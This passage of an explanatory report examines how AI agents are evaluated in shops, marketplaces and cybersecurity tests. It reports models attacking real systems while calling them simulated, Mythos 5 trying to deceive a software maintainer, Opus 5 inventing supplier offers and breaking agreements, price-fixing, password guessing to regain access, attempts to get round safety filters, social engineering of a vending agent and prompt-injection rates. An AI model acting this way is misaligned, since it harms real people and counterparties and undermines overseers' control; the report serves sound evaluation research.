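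Anthropic considers the compulsory checks among the most useful changes. It is less clear that the AI chief executive helped, and Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money in spite of it. After it was introduced, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

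The customers had changed too. Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, so some of the improvement may have come from facing easier opponents. Those who still wanted to test the agent found other weaknesses. One convinced it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Another nearly got it to sign an onion contract that US law forbids, but a colleague pointed out the problem.

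To find new opponents, Anthropic gave the shop's agent to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested the set-ups from both phases. The machine arrived in the newsroom in mid-November 2025, according to the AI Incident Database. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that the agent had $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase without approval. Over three weeks, the reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) lists a free PlayStation and a live fish among the results and puts the loss at hundreds of dollars. *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* (Toohey, 2025) puts it at more than $1,000.

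The customers seem to account for much of the difference between the two workplaces, since the reporters' job was to find ways to break the agent. But this wasn't a controlled comparison. The two shops also differed in their stock and how long they ran, and the published losses don't separate the older set-up from the newer one. The newsroom results are also a poor guide to what would happen in an office where nearly everyone pays for their snacks. Still, a single persuasive customer can empty the machine, so an owner can't rely on how the average customer behaves.

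Vendo, a later agent from Andon Labs, faced a similar audience in 2026, when about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune (2026) tried to break it while it bought supplies for a conference. It refused to get them edible insects, firearms or marijuana. That is encouraging, but refusing forbidden goods is a different skill from refusing a discount to someone with a plausible sob story. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune that the AI does better with simpler businesses. Vending machines go well, while a café and a retail store are messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators.

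### Bargaining for real people

Project Deal, the market in which Claude models traded the belongings of Anthropic's staff, came closer to a controlled test. Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and goods. In two copies, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

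This design lets us compare prices for the same object. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer and seller behind the agents. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12.

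The price differences between models are smaller than the raw averages suggested. Haiku and Opus buyers paid Opus sellers prices that differed by $5.55 on average, but by $2.45 for the same item, so more than half of the average gap probably came from differences in the items sold.

Twenty-eight people had Opus acting for them in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

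Project Deal's main limitation as field evidence is that staff met and exchanged goods from only one of its four markets, and every agent in that market was Opus. The deals between unequal agents concerned real belongings and real people's wishes, but nobody carried them out. The price differences are therefore good evidence of bargaining skill in a realistic setting, but nobody yet knows whether a person who had really paid too much would have noticed.

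### When the test turns out to be real

Developers mostly look for dangerous behaviour in simulations. A common objection is that a model may behave badly there only because it detects nothing is at stake. Several accidents during cybersecurity tests provide evidence on this objection, because the models harmed or tried to harm real targets while describing them as simulated.

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had said that the models seemed to believe their targets were part of the exercise. It now considers that explanation too generous, especially for Claude Mythos 5. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to recognise a real system. When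 Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. The company sees a milder form in Fable 5's excuses for price-fixing in the business simulations.

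The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. In reruns, it went ahead much less often when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns. Someone who had only the original record would have wrongly concluded that the model could be relied on to stop.

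In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident during testing in which it had deliberately given models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to deceive the maintainer of an unrelated software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

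Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that case in a simulation with no internet access. They started just before the attack and gave the model a summary of its work so far. They added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the target.

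With about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. When left to continue, it attacked anyway, including in every run with all 16 insertions. Explicitly telling the model not to attack worked much better, but it still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays, an explicit warning about harm to real people, inserted before the attack began, cut the share of runs in which Mythos 5 started it from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped of its own accord in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that the people were real. Anthropic attributes this to momentum, in which the model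 reads its own progress notes and becomes convinced that its plan is sound. The large effect of the early warning appears to contradict the UK replays, but those began when the model was already about to act, so timing may explain much of the difference. The wording of the added information also differed, and the published results don't separate the effect of wording from that of timing.

### What a simulated result is worth

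These replays make it harder to dismiss misconduct in a simulation just because the model said the setting was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasoning about whether the maintainer was real, all of which led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A merely confused model should sometimes have made the opposite mistake. The researchers advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

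Asking a model about its conduct is a poor substitute for observing it. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all of them Claude, showed a clear gap.

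Good behaviour in a simulation is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in these replays, but its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be taking an alignment test, and this awareness was generally associated with not attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Either model may be safer than Mythos 5 or just better at noticing a test.

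The replays were all simulations, so they don't measure how often a model would attack if it received the same information in reality. The original setting was also unusual, because the models' task was to break into a system and the safeguards that normally block such work were off. UK AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* also notes that the investigation covered only cybersecurity, so it is unclear whether an agent that runs a shop would reason in the same way.

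Models behaved very differently in the same situation. In replays of one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so 0 to 13% of the time, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misconduct this severe. They had never included the kind of environment that exposed it, a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution.

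### Separating causes in the field

The effects recorded in real use happened in real conditions, so researchers don't have to infer them from a test. Drivers paid the higher petrol prices, and the newsroom's shop lost its stock. The causes are harder to identify, because people who run a business change whatever they think will help, often several things at once.

Luck can also affect results when the stakes are real. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished the first season of Alpha Arena, a trading contest between six models, with $12,231, while GPT-5 finished with $4,126. But the organisers' own post, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, had warned that early successes might be luck.

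Even full access to a system may not reveal the cause of its behaviour. Anthropic could examine its own training data but found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It did find that more alignment training reduced the problem on a separate test.

Some of the missing information on petrol prices would be fairly easy to collect. Clark and Ershov propose that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software that stations use. Economists could then compare towns where rivals share a program with towns where they use different ones, to see whether a common supplier accounts for the higher margins. Because stations choose their own suppliers, the economists would also have to rule out other differences between the towns.

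## Designing an evaluation for a deployed system

A company that wants to release an agent can't wait for years of records like those from the German petrol stations. It has to decide beforehand, from tests that it can afford. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Describe the expected use: which opponents the agent will meet, under what rules, and how often. If the agents will exchange free text, the test needs free text too. Mammadli and colleagues note that their games, in which models only choose actions, understate both persuasion and its risks.
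2. Choose the scores in advance, and record lies and broken rules separately from money. The choice can decide the winner. In the production game that Mammadli and colleagues used, Llama 3.3 70B earned the most, but Llama 3.1 8B came first once low running costs counted as much as earnings.
3. Sample several opponents of each kind and several versions of the rules, and keep some opponents hidden from the developers.
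4. Run every candidate in every combination of opponents and rules, with the harness and safeguards that customers will get.
5. Repeat each combination often enough that luck is unlikely to decide the result.
6. Publish the full table first, and only then an average, with its weights.

The last step takes little effort, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 illustrates why it matters. Anthropic tested how often attackers could hijack its models by prompt injection. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason at length and had no extra safeguards.

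| Model | Coding | Operating a computer | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

Mythos 5 looks about as robust as Opus 5 in the first two columns, but attacks on it while browsing succeeded eight times as often. The attackers and the harness both differed between columns, so the table doesn't show which caused the difference. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no browsing attack succeeded against Mythos 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Buyers of the complete product therefore need results measured with its safeguards on, rather than results for the model alone.

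### A worked example

Suppose that a wholesaler wants an agent to trade on an online marketplace and has two candidates, A and B. The other traders' agents are either conciliatory or hard bargainers, and the marketplace either enforces promises or doesn't. The tests produce these scores:

| Opponents | Promises | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciliatory | Enforced | 70 | 50 | +20 |
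| Conciliatory | Not enforced | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Hard bargainers | Enforced | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| Hard bargainers | Not enforced | 20 | 50 | −30 |

If all four combinations count equally, B leads by 50 to 45. But suppose that 70% of the wholesaler's trade resembles the first row and the rest is spread evenly over the other three. A's average is then

$$0.7\times70+0.1\times50+0.1\times40+0.1\times20=60$$

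and A leads by 60 to 50. The wholesaler may not trust its figure of 70%, so it helps to know where the answer changes. If the first row has share $s$ and the others split the remainder, the two models tie when

$$70s+\frac{50+40+20}{3}(1-s)=50$$

which gives $s=40\%$. A wholesaler who is confident that the true share is somewhere between 55% and 85% can choose A without settling the exact number.

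B does better in the worst case. It never scores below 50, while A drops to 20. How much this should count depends on what a score of 20 would mean. The average is a reasonable guide if it means a thin profit in a bad month, but if it means bankruptcy, having even 10% of trade in the last row may be too risky.

The wholesaler could also use both models. It may not know who it is dealing with, but it can read the marketplace's terms. Using A where promises are enforced and B elsewhere averages 63, better than either model alone.

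### When everyone buys model A

The 70% figure applies to the market before A became popular. If A is a hard bargainer, each trader who adopts it replaces a conciliatory opponent with a hard one. Under either set of rules, A scores 30 points less against hard bargainers than against conciliatory ones. Its average would therefore fall by 0.3 points for every percentage point of trade that shifts from conciliatory to hard opponents, while B's would stay at 50.

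A's 10-point lead disappears once a third of all trade has shifted, which raises the hard bargainers' share from 20% to about 53%. If every opponent bargained hard, A would average 36. The original test would have been right about the market it described, but its result would have helped to create a different market where its conclusion no longer held.

If traders keep switching to whichever model earns more, and B's users remain conciliatory, A's share should settle at about half of the accounts, where the two models earn about the same. This assumes that the marketplace's rules don't change. If many traders bargain hard, the marketplace might start enforcing promises more strictly, which would help A.

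### Separating the model from its circumstances

Asking how much better A is than B in general has an answer here, but not a very useful one. Each of A's leads in the table is the sum of an overall difference and two adjustments:

$$L=-5\pm15\pm10$$

The model effect is −5, A's average lead across the four combinations. The interaction with opponents is 15, which is added against conciliatory agents and subtracted against hard bargainers. The interaction with rules is 10, which is added when promises are enforced and subtracted when they are not. In the first row, −5 + 15 + 10 gives the lead of 20, and in the last row, −5 − 15 − 10 gives −30. Real results would usually leave a remainder, because the effect of a rule may depend on who is playing.

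To calculate these numbers, the wholesaler has to test both models in every combination. If it tested A only against conciliatory agents and B only against hard bargainers, it couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the models or the opponents, however many runs it did.

The evaluation also needs more than a handful of runs. If a model's score typically varies by 15 points from one run to the next, five runs of each model in each combination can reliably detect a lead of about 19 points on the 70% weighting. Detecting the actual lead of 10 points takes about 19 runs per combination, or 152 in total, and detecting the overall difference of 5 points takes about 36 per combination. Five runs would be just about enough to detect that A's lead is 30 points larger against conciliatory agents, but not that it is 20 points larger with enforcement.

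Many published comparisons have the same problem. On the Andon Labs leaderboard for the solo vending test, Claude Opus 5 ranks $245 above Claude Opus 4.7, but the range given for Opus 4.7 lies entirely within the range for Opus 5.

The number of runs needed also depends on the game. Mammadli and colleagues measured how often a smaller batch of runs ranked two models in the same order as their full batch of 300. Reaching 95% agreement took 20 runs in the production game and 200 in Colonel Blotto, where the models all divided their forces in much the same way. They expect models to become harder to tell apart in zero-sum games, because none can beat another once they all play close to the equilibrium. They therefore recommend general-sum games for tests that need to keep distinguishing between models.

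These run counts don't account for variety within each group of opponents, so the wholesaler also has to spread its runs over many different hard bargainers.

### Which claims a test can support

In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol won three of its four Arena games against Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, according to Andon Labs. The published results are enough to show that GPT-6 Sol won these games, but that is a weak claim. If the three models were equally good, one of them would still win at least three of four games a third of the time. The size of GPT-6 Sol's lead and its solo results make luck less likely than the win count alone suggests.

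To claim that a model tends to behave a certain way, an evaluator needs to define the behaviour in advance and test the model repeatedly with different opponents and rules. Opus 5.5 repeatedly refused to collude, which is good evidence of a tendency in that market, but the evidence came from a few games with the same two rivals.

The claim "It will behave so in use" also requires test conditions that match real use and some reason to believe that the model doesn't act differently when tested. The second requirement is getting harder to meet. In findings that Anthropic reprints in the system card, UK AISI showed Opus 5 pairs of records, one from real use and one a synthetic imitation, and the model picked out the real one 95% of the time. Without prompting, it said it might be in a test in only 9.8% of UK AISI's main scenarios, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. UK AISI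 therefore says it can't be confident that good results in its tests represent behaviour after release.

### What evaluators test now

Published tests cover only part of what such a procedure would need. A survey that screened 500 search results and followed up a few other leads found 32 papers that evaluate several language-model agents together. It sorted them by what can go wrong, and a paper could count more than once:

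- 26 papers tested miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- About half tested conflict, in which agents with partly opposed goals produce a bad outcome.
- Five tested collusion, in which agents cooperate when they shouldn't.

All five papers on collusion used party games. Three used hidden-team games (two Avalon, one Werewolf) and two used word-guessing games. The rules require players to deceive each other, so these games test whether a model could collude, not whether it would without that requirement. Few of the 32 papers used settings that matched the dangers developers usually plan for. Three covered persuasion, one autonomous operation and one AI research.

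One person did all the sorting for the survey. Its references stop in 2025, so it doesn't include later research on cartels and on cheats that spread. But it proposes a useful, more realistic test in which two AI researchers, one supervising the other, are secretly told to misreport whether a safety method works. They succeed if they convince a neutral judge.

Developers have filled some of this gap by borrowing tests from outside companies. According to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), Anthropic cited the model's $8,017 in the solo vending test, against a previous best of $5,478, as evidence of better long-term planning. It also treated the model's price-fixing and false claims in the test as a warning about how the model pursued a goal. Reporting both was sensible, because the profit alone would have looked like pure progress.

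*Andon Labs* reports that the company tested an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview in the Arena because Anthropic couldn't provide the final one. That version was substantially more aggressive than its predecessors. It turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and then threatened to cut off supplies. Based on its own tests of character, Anthropic expected the final model to do at least modestly better. That may be right, but nobody had run the final model in the Arena.

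The Opus 5 system card has no section on Vending-Bench. Anthropic had another of its models, Mythos 5, review a draft of the card's alignment chapter, and the review recommended admitting that the behavioural audit had limited coverage of settings with several agents. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to add such settings. Developers may also be quicker to publicise competitions that their models win. For example, Sam Altman publicised GPT-5.5's win over Opus 4.7 in the Arena in a post relayed by Blockchain.News.

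### The disagreement over Claude Opus 5

The missing coverage mattered within a week. Anthropic published the card on 24 July 2026 and described Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on the audit. Quartz (2026) reported that Opus 5 produced the fewest deceptive outputs of the models compared. By 30 July, the press was describing how it had behaved in the Arena. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 invented better offers from competing suppliers, and that it abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 without telling Kimi K3 for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut its prices.

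Anthropic's audit was very different from the July Arena round. An AI investigator took the model through about 1,600 mostly handwritten scenarios, twice each, playing the users and often simulating the tools. A judge model then scored every session on several dozen traits. Most traits are irrelevant to most scenarios, so Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The audit compared Opus 5 with other Claude models, none of which played in the Arena round. Opus 5 could therefore be the most honest of the Claude models and still lie often when it competes with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

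The Arena rewarded only profit and never punished misconduct, which may help explain why a model with such a good audit deceived so often. TechFeed makes the same point and cautions against calling the results contradictory. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the same incentives and broke far fewer agreements, so incentives are probably not the whole explanation.

Opus 5 may also have decided that the suppliers and rivals weren't real. Both tests were simulations, so this explanation works only if the model treated the Arena as a game and took the audit more seriously, perhaps because it resembled real work or an honesty test. But TechFeed reports that Opus 5 turned down one price floor because it might break the Sherman Act, the US law against cartels. A model that was sure nothing was real would have little reason to worry about antitrust law, though it might have been playing a law-abiding manager.

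The definitions also differ. Anthropic's measure of user deception covers only deception of human users, whereas the Arena's victims were suppliers and rival agents. Lies to a supplier could count under the audit's general category for misaligned behaviour, but they would not affect the user-deception score. The audit's investigators and judge were all Claude models, which may share Opus 5's standard for what counts as ordinary bargaining.

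Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Test | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Different definitions | Have Anthropic's judge score the Arena records, and apply Andon Labs' rule for lies to the audit records | Each set of records looks better or worse depending on who scores it |
| Different incentives | Replay the same Arena moments with fines for lying, or with honesty as a stated goal | Deception falls |
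| Belief that the setting is unreal | Replay them with the same incentives and increasingly strong evidence of real counterparties | Deception falls |

Rescoring needs no new runs, so it should come first. The other two tests belong in one experiment, because the explanations may combine. A model might lie only when only profit counts and the victim seems imaginary. Two levels of incentive, two levels of realism and three kinds of victim (a user, a supplier and a rival) make 12 conditions. With 50 replays of each, the experiment could detect a difference of about 11 percentage points in how often the model lies between the two levels of incentive.

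The realism test is the hardest to get right. In the UK replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the model could say that its target was a real person and attack anyway, so adding evidence that the situation is real may not change its behavior. A stronger version would have the model negotiate small orders with real suppliers, while staff check every message before it is sent.

According to Andon Labs, the next model, Opus 5.5, stopped colluding but still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. This is a further reason to keep the measures separate, since a single deception score could have shown a modest improvement without showing which behaviors had stopped.

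### Keeping the cost down

A developer could object that testing every combination is too expensive. The 152 runs in the wholesaler's example would cost about $16,000 at GPT-6 Sol's price for a solo vending year and about $72,000 at Opus 5.5's. Adding opponents and rules would multiply the cost.

The evaluation needs considerably fewer runs if they are concentrated where they affect the decision. If the first combination makes up 70% of use, it should get most of the runs. With 25 runs of each model there and four of each in every other combination, 74 runs can detect the same 10-point lead as 152 spread evenly. Four runs of each model are also just enough to notice a gap as large as the 30 points in the last row.

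Testing in stages reduces the work further. Five rules with three settings each make 243 environments, but 11 well-chosen ones can include every pair of settings at least once. A first round of short replays in those 11 could catch many of the failures that depend on one or two settings. Full-length runs can then focus on the combinations where problems appeared or that could change the choice of model. This approach can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined.

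To find rare failures, an evaluator needs to search for them actively instead of adding more random runs. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and it uses attackers that learn from their attempts. In its coding test, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. Reporting only the average success rate would make the model look safer than it is against a persistent attacker.

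A search like this doesn't show how common a failure will be. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up, and they risk detection each time they try, so its test may overstate the danger. The test may also understate the danger, because the coding attacker had trained against earlier models, and the Go experiments showed how much an attacker can gain by training against the current one.

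### Opponents that don't exist yet

Developers cannot test an agent against models that competitors have not yet released, but they can test it against copies of itself. If the agent sells well, it will meet those copies in deployment, so the evaluation should include a test in which every participant is a copy, even if no such market exists today. Developers can also train opponents specifically to beat the agent, which gives some idea of what a capable newcomer might do.

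The rest has to come from monitoring after release. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an early example, a network of seven real vending machines with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales. The company monitored how well the agents did the job and whether they misbehaved, such as by scamming customers. With so few users, the company could hardly have measured rare problems. Even if 500 independent customers have no trouble, the true rate of problems could still be as high as about 0.6%.

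Larger records can reveal rare behaviour that tests miss. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company caught occasional attempts to get round safety filters and network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. In one of the rarer cases, an earlier version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 sessions, an audit of 3,200 sessions has a 73% chance of missing it.

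Monitoring should cover the opponents as well as the agent. The wholesaler knows that its choice should change if hard bargainers reach about 53% of its trade, so it can track how other agents respond to its offers and repeat the tests well before their share gets that high. It would have to keep monitoring for a long time, because the effect at the German petrol stations took about a year to appear.
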